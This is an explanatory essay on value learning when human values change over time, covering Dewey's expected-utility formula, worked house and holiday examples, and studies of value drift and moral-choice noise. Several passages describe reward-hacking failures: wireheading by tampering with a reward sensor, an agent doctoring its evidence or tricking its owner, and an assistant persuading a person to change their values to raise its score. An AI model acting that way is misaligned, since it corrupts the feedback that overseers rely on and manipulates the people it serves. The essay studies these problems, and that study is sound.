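# Value learning when human values change over time

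## How a value learner calculates when values are fixed

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a system learns what people value instead of being given a finished goal. The system starts out unsure what people value, collects evidence, and acts on its current estimate. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, defined such systems, called them value learners, and gave them a formula for choosing actions. Later writers have mostly assumed, for simplicity, that the values being learned don't change.

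People's values change as they age, raise children, argue with friends or talk to persuasive software. This section starts with the simpler case, where values are fixed, because understanding it makes it easier to see what a value learner should do when values change.

### Why a system should learn its goal

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives reasons to expect that writing down a machine's goal directly will go badly. One of its examples is an early proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to train a program to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, then build a powerful system that brings about as much recognised happiness as it can. The easiest way to score well on that goal is to manufacture huge numbers of small animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. If the designers insist on real humans, drugging people becomes the best route. If they forbid drugs, the system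 can stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Each patch rules out one strategy, but the system keeps searching for others. Hibbard later accepted the criticism.

Soares compares the problem to recognising cats in a video. Hardly anyone could write a correct rule for this by hand, yet programmers can train a system to recognise them. Perhaps the same indirect approach would work for values.

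Reinforcement learning looks like such a route. The system receives a number, the reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more of it, so people can steer it by rewarding whatever pleases them. Dewey objects that such an agent's goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a human goal. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately clever program tries to win, but a clever enough one can tamper with its own reward sensor so that it always reads 1, which is called wireheading. A program that scored the position on the board instead of the sensor reading would gain nothing from tampering. But somebody would have to write the scoring rule by hand, which is Hibbard's problem again.

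A value learner aims at good states of the world and treats rewards, comments and choices as evidence about which states are good. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an owner who keeps describing some of a machine's actions as "friendly". A reward learner might come to treat hearing the word as its goal, whereas a value learner treats the word as evidence of something it can't observe directly. Tricking the owner into saying "friendly" more often would only make the word less reliable evidence.

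That is the ideal case, and Everitt and Hutter warn that the simplest versions of several concrete value-learning methods are still open to wireheading, because the agent may doctor its own evidence until it points to a goal that is easy to satisfy. The other half of Dewey's argument, against reinforcement learning, is also disputed. Dewey criticises an agent that by definition maximises reward, but some alignment researchers reply that training a system with rewards need not produce such an agent, since rewards can shape what a system does without becoming its goal. If they are right, the case against reinforcement learning is weaker than Dewey made it. Designers would still need to know what goal to train the system to pursue, and value learning is one answer to that.

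### Dewey's formula

In the formula, a utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that a person values more. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action with an even chance of producing a utility of 10 or 2 has an expected utility of 6.

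An ordinary expected-utility calculation has one utility function in it. Dewey's has a whole pool of candidate utility functions, each with a probability. For every available action *a*, the value learner works out

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | e, a) × ( Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h) )

and takes the action with the highest V. The sign Σ means "add up over all of them", and the upright bar means "given".

Here, *e* is the evidence, meaning everything the system has done and observed so far, and *h* is one complete possible history, which includes that past and continues to the end of the period that matters. P(h | e, a) is the probability of *h* given the evidence and the choice of action *a*. This term represents the system's beliefs about facts, such as whether the train will run or whether the roof leaks.

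U is one of the candidate utility functions, and U(h) is the score it gives to the history *h*. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything that happens in *h*. Multiplying the two and adding over the candidates gives the average score of that one future, accounting for uncertainty about values. The outer sum then averages over futures.

The agent learns about values entirely through P(U | h), which the formula does not supply. Dewey's agents can learn any utility function, but only if the designers first specify what counts as evidence about it. Designers must decide what a sigh, a purchase or a complaint indicates about a person's values, and a bad decision produces a system that learns the wrong values with great confidence. The full calculation is also infeasible, because no computer can list every possible history.

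P(U | h) depends on the whole future history, not only on the evidence the agent already has. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online essay on Dewey's paper, explains why with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The drone does not know whether the customer is at home or at work, and it can find out for a small cost. If it evaluates the plan of finding out using its current 50/50 uncertainty, both destinations look equally good and the information seems worthless. The drone values checking only if it scores each future by what it would know in that future.

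Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives a numerical example of the same mistake. His agent assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that baking cakes is good and that killing people is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may ask which hypothesis is right before it acts. If the agent scores everything by its present 50–50 split, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it kills three people without asking. Under the version of Dewey's formula that Armstrong uses, the agent has a 0.5 probability of hearing "cake" and scoring 1, and a 0.5 probability of hearing "death" and scoring 3. Asking is then worth 2, so the agent asks.

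### A house for ten years

Suppose an assistant has to choose a home where a person will live for ten years, either in the country or in a town. It has two candidate utility functions. Under values A the person mainly wants quiet, and under values B the person mainly wants company. From what it has seen so far, the assistant gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. Suppose also that either move is certain to go through and that the assistant will learn nothing more about the person afterwards. Each action then leads to a single history, so the outer sum has one term and the assistant only has to average over values.

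| Home | Yearly score under A (0.7) | Yearly score under B (0.3) | Expected score per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Town | 4 | 8 | 5.2 |

The country's expected value per year is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and the town's is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2. Over ten years the totals are 76 for the country and 52 for the town, so the assistant picks the country. It would make the same choice for any probability of A above one half.

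The assistant would do better if it could get a frank answer before signing anything. With probability 0.7 it would learn that A is right and choose the country for a score of 100, and with probability 0.3 it would learn that B is right and choose the town for a score of 80, which gives an average of 94. A reliable answer is therefore worth up to 18 points. The scheme is attractive in practice because it gives a system that is unsure what people want a reason to find out.

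The result also depends on how the scores under A and B are scaled relative to each other, which the table doesn't show. A person's choices determine a utility function only up to its scale and zero point, so tripling every score under B would describe a B-person's choices equally well. But it would reverse the decision, because the town would then win by 10.0 to 8.8 a year. Someone has to put A and B on a common scale before averaging, and the formula doesn't specify how.

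### One unknown function that never changes

The 0.7 in the example reflects the assistant's uncertainty about whether the person has values A or values B. The calculation assumes that the person had the same values last year and will still have them in year ten. Multiplying one year's score by ten depends on that assumption.

Everitt and Hutter explicitly assume that values are fixed. In their model, every reward the agent sees is evidence about a "true utility function" that the agent doesn't know. The agent updates its beliefs about this function as it learns, but the function itself doesn't change, so old evidence counts as much as new. If a person spent every weekend alone at twenty and gives a party every Friday at fifty, the agent has to treat these facts as conflicting evidence about one set of tastes. It must conclude that at least one of them is misleading, because none of its hypotheses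 allows both to have been accurate at the time.

Dewey's formula does not handle changing values, even though P(U | h) differs from one history to another. As *Value learners & wireheading* points out, the inner sum as a whole is just another function from histories to numbers, so the system is maximising a single utility function, which its designers fixed when they chose the candidates and the rules of evidence. A designer could include candidates with dates in them, such as "quiet until forty, company afterwards", but would still have to decide which date's values to use when scoring each year.

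Newer work considers far more candidate goals but still assumes that only one is correct. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant pursue one shared reward function that the assistant cannot see. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a method for playing such games with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier studies had handled around ten. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly and share the same reward function throughout. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) find that alignment practice generally models a person's preferences with one static function.

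The assumption of fixed values also underlies the case for maximising expected utility. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that the best arguments for doing so presume an agent whose values are stable enough for a single utility function to represent them. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning a complete human utility function from behaviour, allows the learner unlimited data, including simulations that place a person in any situation with invented memories. A commenter objected that someone with different experiences would be a different person with different values. The essay's author replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed, and suggested starting from the person as they are today, but didn't show why the present is the right time to choose.

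### The changes this leaves out

The assumption that values are fixed leaves out, among other things, how they change as people age. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and compared how each person ranked nine basic values at the start and end. The average correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. It was lowest among Millennials, at 0.48. Some of the apparent change is probably noise in the answers, since people's relative standing on a given value correlated at only 0.53 between surveys one year apart.

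The same study found clear differences between generations. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used a larger sample from the same panel, 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. They found few differences between generations, but individuals' values continued to change. The Dutch evidence that values differ between generations is therefore weaker than the evidence that they change as people age, though Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite large cross-national surveys in which generations differ.

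In *Entry into Parenthood and Gender Role Attitudes*, Grinza, Devicienti and colleagues (2020) used British data and found that women's views on how couples should divide paid and unpaid work became more traditional after a first child. Men's views did not change on average, but the views of both men and women who had been progressive before the birth shifted.

Persuasion changes people's views faster, but more of the change wears off. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation with an AI system moved people's views on universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, ten times the effect of the eight-week covert campaign. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that about 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained five to ten months later. Both papers measured opinions, which change more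 easily than values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found a similar pattern in reported value priorities, which shifted towards self-interest after a brief exchange with a language model and had largely returned to their earlier state by the next task.

Any of these changes would complicate the choice of house. The assistant's evidence may reflect values the person no longer holds, so it must work out what the person values now. If the person wants quiet this year and company in six years, the calculation must specify which date's values should score the later years. And if the assistant can persuade the person to love the countryside, it can raise its score without finding a better house, so the calculation must also handle cases where the AI can alter the values it is supposed to serve.

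## Inferring values that move: change, better knowledge or noise

Suppose the assistant from the house example has watched someone spend quiet weekends at home for years, and this spring the person starts going out every Saturday. The person's values may have changed, so that they now want company more than quiet. They may have wanted company all along and only just found out, or the assistant may have misread the earlier weekends. The recent Saturdays may also be noise, for example because a friend was visiting or the person was bored.

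How the assistant should use the old evidence depends on which explanation is right. If the person's values changed, the quiet weekends are good evidence of what they used to value but not of what they value now. If the person has come to know themselves better, the recent weekends are the better guide to what they valued in both periods. If the variation is noise, the assistant should pool all the weekends and weight them equally. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes much the same decision for chatbots that keep a profile of their user. For each new observation, the chatbot has to revise the profile, leave it unchanged or store the observation separately.

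Better knowledge is easy to mistake for a change in values. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension that prompted them to rate a chatbot's answers immediately and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Of 182 conversations, 71 got a second rating. Ratings of trust shifted, mostly downward, and participants attributed this to having checked the answers against other sources. They presumably wanted trustworthy answers all along and had learned more about whether they had got them. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but a system that interpreted the lower ratings as a change in what the participants wanted would have been wrong.

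### The compression test

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell propose a way to tell change from better knowledge. They start from a claim in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that people have beliefs about their own values and revise those beliefs as they would any others. The evidence for these beliefs comes from the brain's reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust. Someone who enjoys a dish of escamoles concludes that escamoles are good. On hearing that escamoles are ant larvae, they feel disgust and lower their estimate of how good the dish is. Later they reflect that any insect disgusts them, whatever they value, and partly raise the estimate again.

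In a follow-up essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell ask what these beliefs are about. They answer that a person's values are whatever consistent valuation gives the most compact description of the reward signals. They compare this to watching a computer-generated object on a television. The object doesn't exist, but assuming that the pictures show one object from many angles makes them much easier to predict.

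If the screen consistently shows one shape early on and a different shape later, "first this object, then that one" is the shorter description, and the object has changed. If the viewer notices a patch that was also in the earlier pictures, only the viewer's beliefs have changed. By the same test, values have changed if two sets of values compress the evidence better than one.

Wentworth and Lorell give ageing and pregnancy as examples of real change, since the body produces different reward signals over a long period. Their example of better knowledge is a person who thinks they want power even at some cost to others. When the chance comes, they feel more squeamish than they expected about gaining it at other people's expense. On reflection, they realise they would have felt the same way at any earlier time. Their values stayed the same throughout, but they had been wrong about what those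 values were.

An example shows how the test compares change with noise. Suppose that a person with values A spends 80% of weekends quietly and a person with values B spends 20% quietly. Recording an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a weekend that fits the person's values takes 0.32 bits and one that doesn't takes 2.32. Ten quiet weekends followed by ten sociable ones take 26.4 bits to record if the person had values A throughout. The description "A, then B" takes 6.4 bits for the weekends and 4.2 bits to state which of the 19 possible dates the switch fell on. The total is 10.7 bits, so the description with two sets of values is much shorter.

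If only the last two of the twenty weekends are sociable, describing the choices with one set of values takes 10.4 bits. That is still fewer than describing them with a change in values, so the test treats the two weekends as noise. A third sociable weekend raises that to 12.4 bits, and the test now favours a change. Wentworth and Lorell apply the test to reward signals, but this example uses choices because an assistant can usually see a person's choices and not their reward signals.

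Drugs complicate this inference because they may corrupt the evidence. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a person who feels a drug rush should conclude that something is interfering with the reward signal, just as a viewer whose screen turns half blue would blame the television. Steven Byrnes, a neuroscience and AI safety researcher, doubts this in the comments. He points out that some people who take a drug say they like it and want more, and do not regard the feeling as an intrusion. He also describes someone whose allergy pill makes them more and more tired, until they stop blaming the pill and just want to go to bed, even if they have work to do.

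Byrnes thinks that people call an urge foreign when the thought of themselves pursuing it feels bad. The reply is that this fits the original model, because people can assign one value to a thing and a different value to being someone who pursues it. That accounts for how people feel about their urges, but it doesn't give an outside observer a rule for which signals to discard. The observer needs independent knowledge of how the signals go wrong, such as what the drug does.

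Another commenter raises the case of salt-starved rats. The rats find salt unpleasant at first but rewarding once they lack it, so a naive reading of the signals is that they have come to value salt. The commenter finds it more insightful to suppose that the rats valued homeostasis, a stable internal balance, all along. The reply from the authors' side is that the test already allows for this. If "always values homeostasis" compresses the signals better than two separate sets of values, then the rats' values did not change.

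The reply is sound, but the verdict then depends on which candidate values the observer has thought of. Someone could also redescribe ageing as a single fixed rule, like the earlier "quiet until forty, company afterwards". The homeostasis rule is better justified because it also predicts thirst and the search for warmth. The rule about forty has to include both sets of values and the age at which they switch, so it's no shorter than saying that the values changed.

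### A hidden state that moves

The compression test uses a whole record, but an assistant also needs a running estimate. The simplest way to get one is a hidden Markov model. The hidden state is what the person values now, either A or B. A transition model gives the chance that values move from one year to the next. A choice model gives the chance of each choice under each state, which allows for noise. The assistant repeatedly forecasts how values may have moved, then corrects the forecast with the next choice.

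Suppose the person chooses between a remote cabin and a group tour for their holiday each year. Under values A they pick the cabin 80% of the time, and under values B they pick the tour 80% of the time. Each year there is a 0.1 probability that their values switch, in either direction. As in the house example, the assistant starts with a 0.7 probability that the person has values A.

For the first year, the forecast for A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, because the person may have stayed with A or moved from B. When the person picks the group tour, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each possibility by the probability of that choice under it, which gives 0.66 × 0.2 = 0.132 for A and 0.34 × 0.8 = 0.272 for B. A's share of the total is 0.132 / 0.404, or 0.33. The later years work the same way, and the last column shows the results for an assistant that sees the same choices but assumes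 fixed values.

| Year | Forecast P(A) | Holiday chosen | P(A) after the choice | P(A) if values are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | Tour | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.36 | Tour | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.20 | Cabin | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The fixed-values assistant would reach 0.37 whatever order the three holidays came in. The other assistant reaches 0.50 because the cabin came last, and it gives older choices less weight since values may have changed in the meantime. Its forecasting step moves the probability a fifth of the way towards one half each year, so with no new evidence, a probability of 0.9 would fall to 0.54 after ten years.

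Over a longer record, the two assistants reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the person picks the cabin ten years running and then the tour twice. The assistant that assumes fixed values still puts P(A) above 0.9999, and it would take eight more tours to bring that back to its starting value of 0.7. The assistant that allows values to change puts P(A) at 0.28. It also re-estimates the person's past values, and gives a probability of 0.99 that they had values A in year five. This estimate would also have fallen if the assistant had decided it misread the person earlier, so the high value means it has concluded that the person changed.

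That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of change. If the yearly chance of a switch is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same twelve holidays leave P(A) at 0.80, and the two tours look mostly like noise. Designers need some way to set the rate, but one person's choices may contain few or no switches from which to estimate it.

The model also cannot represent people who misjudge their own values. Someone who wanted company all along but believed otherwise would pick cabins for ten years, and the model would count this as ten years of values A. To represent the mistake, the hidden state must include both the person's values and their beliefs about those values. The assistant must then choose among more explanations using the same evidence.

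### Conservation of expected evidence

A second test uses conservation of expected evidence, the basic rule of probability that a reasoner's present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after learning more. Someone who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will lower their confidence should lower it today.

The first year of the example illustrates the rule. After the forecast, P(A) is 0.66. The assistant expects to see a tour with probability 0.404, which would lower P(A) to 0.33, and a cabin with probability 0.596, which would raise it to 0.89. The average, 0.404 × 0.33 + 0.596 × 0.89, is 0.66. Either choice will change P(A), but the expected change is zero.

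The drop from 0.70 to 0.66 happened earlier, in the forecasting step, before the assistant had seen anything. It reflects the chance that the person's values had moved. Looking six years ahead, the assistant expects its probability that the person then holds values A to average about 0.55. Learning alone can't produce a predictable fall in P(A), and neither can noise that the assistant has properly allowed for, so such a fall is a sign that the assistant expects values to change.

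People can apply the test to themselves. Someone can coherently forecast a change in their values, such as "I will care less about quiet once I have children." It would be strange for them to be sure that they will discover they never cared about quiet, because anyone sure of that has already discovered it.

In a model that already includes a rate of change, the test only separates changes in values from learning about them. It is more informative for auditing a system that assumes fixed values. Suppose the system assigns A a probability of 0.7 for each of a thousand people, and a year later the average has dropped to 0.5. A drop for one person would mean little, because learning moves individual estimates up and down. A drop in the average means that values changed or that the system was badly calibrated, either in its starting estimates or in how it interpreted the evidence. The test can't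 distinguish these explanations. The rule also assumes honest updating, which may fail when an agent can steer the learning process.

The test applies to probabilities, and applying it directly to behaviour would be misleading. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film viewer who tries many genres before finding that they like thrillers best. The share of thrillers they watch rises predictably even though their taste never changes. An observer who knows that newcomers explore will expect the rise and won't treat it as a change in taste.

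### Methods for drifting preferences

Machine-learning researchers have built working versions of the hidden-state model, mostly to study animals. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour and normally assumes it stays fixed. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) relaxes that assumption by treating the reward as a mixture of several goals whose weights vary smoothly over time, as a mouse in a maze gets tired, drinks its fill or grows curious.

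*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaced the smooth variation with jumps between a few distinct goals, where the chance of each jump depends only on the current goal. This leaves out the effects of fatigue and thirst, which build up over time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) added a memory, but the number of combinations to track grows quickly with the length of that memory. Remembering two steps in a maze with 127 locations means tracking 127², or 16,129, combinations.

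The latest successor avoids that cost by letting a small neural network summarise the history. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, calculate the probability of each goal at each step as

P(goal k) ∝ f(k, given the history) × π(action, given goal k)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". This is the calculation from the holiday table. The second factor is the noisy choice model, and the network f supplies the forecast that came from the fixed rate of 0.1.

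Sheng and colleagues tested the method on ten thirsty mice that had explored a maze in the dark for seven hours, with water available at one spot at most once every 90 seconds. The method found three goals, which they labelled water, home and exploration. It predicted held-out behaviour better than the 2025 method, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73 (closer to zero is better). They also tested it in a simulated grid, where each time the agent hit a barrier, a hidden frustration counter rose and made the agent more likely to give up. The inferred goal followed the counter and switched sharply after repeated hits.

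These methods track goals that change within minutes, and not all such changes should be called value change. A mouse that heads for water and then heads home may have wanted to be hydrated and safe the whole time, just as the rats may always have wanted a stable balance. Sheng and colleagues use the word "intentions", which suits the results better than "values". Their method also needs complete recordings and a model of how actions change the situation, which are available for a maze but hard to get for a person's life.

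Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to a formal compression test. Their algorithm searches for the sequence of reward functions that explains the behaviour with the fewest switches. It works backwards from the end, extends each period as far as a single reward function can explain the behaviour, then starts a new one. They prove that this method finds the minimum number of switches.

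In a simulated five-by-five grid whose rewards switched five times, the algorithm found all five switches from 8 million recorded runs, but on average only 3.5 from a million runs and 1.1 from 200,000. With little data it always underestimated the number of switches, because a simpler explanation could still fit. An assistant that applied the same principle to one person would have far less data and would tend to miss real changes in their values.

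Methods for training language models usually take a cruder approach and give old data less weight. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, each labelled with the one people preferred. It ignores when they expressed the preference, so outdated labels look like errors. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply each example's contribution by γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present, t is the date of the example and γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, an example loses half its weight in about 14 time steps and over 90% of it in 50.

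Son and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with simulated drift. In one test, the preferences shifted gradually from survey answers given in the United States to those given in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, against about 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference. When preferences switched suddenly and late, the gap reached up to 20%. When they didn't drift, the weighted method did as well as ordinary DPO. Because the drift was simulated, the experiments show that the method can follow drift, but not whether real preference data drift in this way.

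A related approach, for methods that update as data arrive, is to keep the size of each correction constant instead of shrinking it over time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) does this so that its estimate can keep following a reward that jumps. Such methods lag behind changes in the person. *PREFER* (2026) simulated a reader whose interest moved from one aspect of product reviews to another, and both versions it tested lagged because feedback came only after each interaction. The version that chose its material with some randomness recovered better; a system that shows people only what it already predicts they will like gets little evidence that their interests have changed.

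These techniques remain exceptions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that even personalised assistants treat the preferences they currently infer as a fixed target. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes alignment to changing preferences as satisfying the current ones while staying close to the model's previous behaviour. Designers then have to set another parameter for how strongly the model keeps to that behaviour.

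More basically, discounting old data treats every cause of disagreement between old and new answers alike. Old answers deserve less weight if people's values changed or if people came to know them better. But if the answers are just noisy, discounting underuses good data and makes the estimate less reliable. To choose a method, designers need to know how much of the variation in people's answers is noise.

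### An experiment with repeated moral choices

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people the same moral questions in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. They recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics, of whom 1,227 passed all the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 people completed all five.

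In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and chose which patient should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient: child dependents, years of life the transplant would add, past drinking, violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the organ. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the facts reordered and the patients swapped between left and right so that people would not recognise the repeats.

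On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly divided. People who took more facts into account also changed their answers more often, as did, modestly, those who took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude from these links that the instability is not just random noise.

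The link with difficulty is weak support for that conclusion. In a standard model of noisy choice, a constant amount of noise flips close calls more often than easy ones, so noise alone would produce the same pattern. People's values are unlikely to change during a session, which lasts 22 minutes on average, so disagreement between repeats within a session could be used to estimate noise. Any extra disagreement between sessions would point to something else, but the study's stability score combines both kinds of repeat.

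Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. They then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on new pairs. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). This is better evidence of real movement, because pure noise should not depend on the gap. But the effect is small, and tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could also produce it.

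They divided the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Weights across sessions | People | What happened over the sessions | Explanations considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important fact | Mental fatigue, or preferences becoming clearer |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | The same, after starting with more facts | The same |
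| Varying | Steady | 55 | Went on using many facts, with similar weights | Preferences not yet formed, or complex deliberation about each case |
| Varying | Shifting | 153 | Went on using many facts, with large shifts in weight | The same, or more random answers after shorter thought |

The differences between the groups affected how accurately AI models predicted their answers. Keswani and colleagues trained two kinds of small neural network on each person's answers separately, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. One kind of network, which gave each patient a priority score, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For GPT-2 the difference was 5 points, though its predictions were worse for every group.

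Some of that gap is expected, because people who answer the same question in different ways are harder to predict. The trend over time is more informative. When the scoring network learned from one session and predicted later ones, its errors on the least stable group increased with the number of questions since training. This happened for three of the four training sessions. So a model of these people went out of date within about a week, whatever the reason.

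The experiment therefore shows that repeated moral answers vary enough to matter for training, but not how much of the variation is moral change. It covered days, whereas values may take years to change, and the participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices collected over time lack information about why people changed, and conclude that learning from choices alone may be fundamentally unable to supply that information.

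### Why choices alone may not settle it

A choice depends on beliefs as well as values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. In another example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination to avoid the flu. If she skipped it next year, she might have stopped minding the flu or stopped believing that the vaccine works. A utility function that records only how much she values vaccination would show the same drop in both cases. To distinguish them, a learner has to represent why she values it.

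Reward functions are also underdetermined even when a person's beliefs are known. Shehab and colleagues point out that someone who walks from one place to another may like the second place or dislike the first. When rewards can vary over time, this ambiguity arises at every step, and infinitely many reward histories fit any behaviour. Their algorithm gets a single answer by choosing a history with few switches, which is a reasonable criterion but one the designers assumed rather than learned from the data.

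Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related limit for people who are still learning what suits them. If an observer knows only that the person's mistakes become negligible on average over time, it can learn which option is best for the person by copying their last choice. But no method can guarantee learning how much better that option is than the others. The observer can infer these differences from how often the person picks each option if it assumes a specific form of noisy choice and knows that the person's own estimates converge on the truth. A value learner needs the differences to calculate expected utility, and it can get them only by making assumptions about the person that the choices may not confirm.

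Changes caused by social influence are even harder to interpret. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay describes moving to a community with different politics and finding a few years later that they had adopted its opinions. They might have heard good arguments or absorbed what their friends approve of. They would vote the same way in either case, and they were unsure whether to endorse the change. Whether such a change is legitimate is a separate question.

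A learner can narrow the possibilities with other kinds of evidence. It can repeat a question within minutes to measure noise, and ask again after the person has seen the results of a choice, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues did. It can also check for known disturbances such as drugs or exhaustion, and ask people for their reasons. But when Keswani and colleagues asked participants which facts had influenced them, the people with the steadiest answers named more facts than their choices reflected. An assistant that asks why someone has started going out on Saturdays should therefore treat the answer as evidence that could be wrong.

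## Scoring an outcome by the values of a particular date

Suppose the assistant has correctly inferred that the person who used to spend weekends at home now wants company. It still has to decide whether to rate the house in year six by the person's present values or by the ones they will hold by then. Better evidence about what the person values at each date can't settle which date should count. Keswani and colleagues, who ran the kidney experiment, raise the same question when they ask which moral preferences AI should align with if those preferences change over time.

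### Two dates in the formula

Dewey's formula scores a history with U(h), which has no place for the time at which someone holds the values. To add one, split the history into years and give every score two dates. U(d, t, x) is the score of an outcome x that happens at the outcome date t, by the values the person holds at the evaluation date d. The value of an action is then

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | e, a) × Σₜ U(d, t, xₜ)

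where xₜ is what happens in year t of the history *h*. As before, the assistant averages over what the person might value, but it now weights each value state *v* by its probability at date d:

U(d, t, x) = Σᵥ P(v at d | h) × Uᵥ(t, x)

In the house example, *v* is either A or B. The probabilities come from a transition model, such as the yearly chance of a switch in the holiday example.

The outcome date stays in the formula because people care about when things happen. Someone may want quiet now and neighbours close by when they are eighty. The second is a present preference about a later year, and a person can hold it without their values changing.

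Designers have to choose d, the date whose values are used to score each year t. Real-time scoring sets d = t, so each year is scored by the values held that year. Initial scoring always sets d = 0, and other rules are possible, such as using the values held at the end. If values never change, all these rules give the same score, so the question doesn't come up in the usual calculation. Adding up the yearly scores is a further assumption, since some achievements, such as finishing a long book, don't belong to any single year.

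### The house when values change

As before, the assistant gives values A (mainly quiet) a probability of 0.7 at the start. But now, each year, a person with values A has a 20% chance of moving to values B (mainly company) for good. P(A) in year t is therefore 0.7 × 0.8ᵗ, counting from t = 0. Real-time scoring uses a different probability for each year:

| Year t | P(A) | Country | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
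| 0 | 0.70 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 7.6 |

The country is better while P(A) is above one half, which is true only for the first two years. This suggests a third plan, to live in the country for two years and then move to town. The ten-year totals are:

| Plan | Initial scoring | Real-time scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Country for ten years | 76 | 45.0 |
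| Town for ten years | 52 | 67.5 |
| Country for two years, then town | 56.8 | 70.6 |

Initial scoring applies the starting probability of 0.7 to every year, so it gives the country and the town the same totals as the fixed-values calculation. With a 20% yearly chance of a switch, real-time scoring reverses the choice and favors the town. It does so whenever the yearly chance is above roughly 8%.

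With fixed values, a frank answer before signing was worth up to 18 points. Under real-time scoring, it is worth nothing if the person can never move again, because the assistant would choose the town whatever the answer. Even someone who certainly has values A today would score 62.1 in town over the ten years and 55.7 in the country.

The planned move scores 3.1 points more than staying in town throughout, so it is worth making if moving subtracts less than that from the score. The assistant can do better if it doesn't fix the date in advance. If it can ask the person about their values every year, and moving subtracts nothing, it can score 86.2 by keeping them in the country while they have values A and moving them when their values change.

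Economists have a formula for the worth of keeping options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who choose a set of options now and will pick one of them later. He shows that someone who never prefers a smaller set to a larger one that contains it can, under certain conditions, be described as uncertain about their future tastes. In the form that the economist Sadowski gives, the value of a set M of options is

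V(M) = Σₛ μ(s) × max uₛ(x), taken over the options x in M

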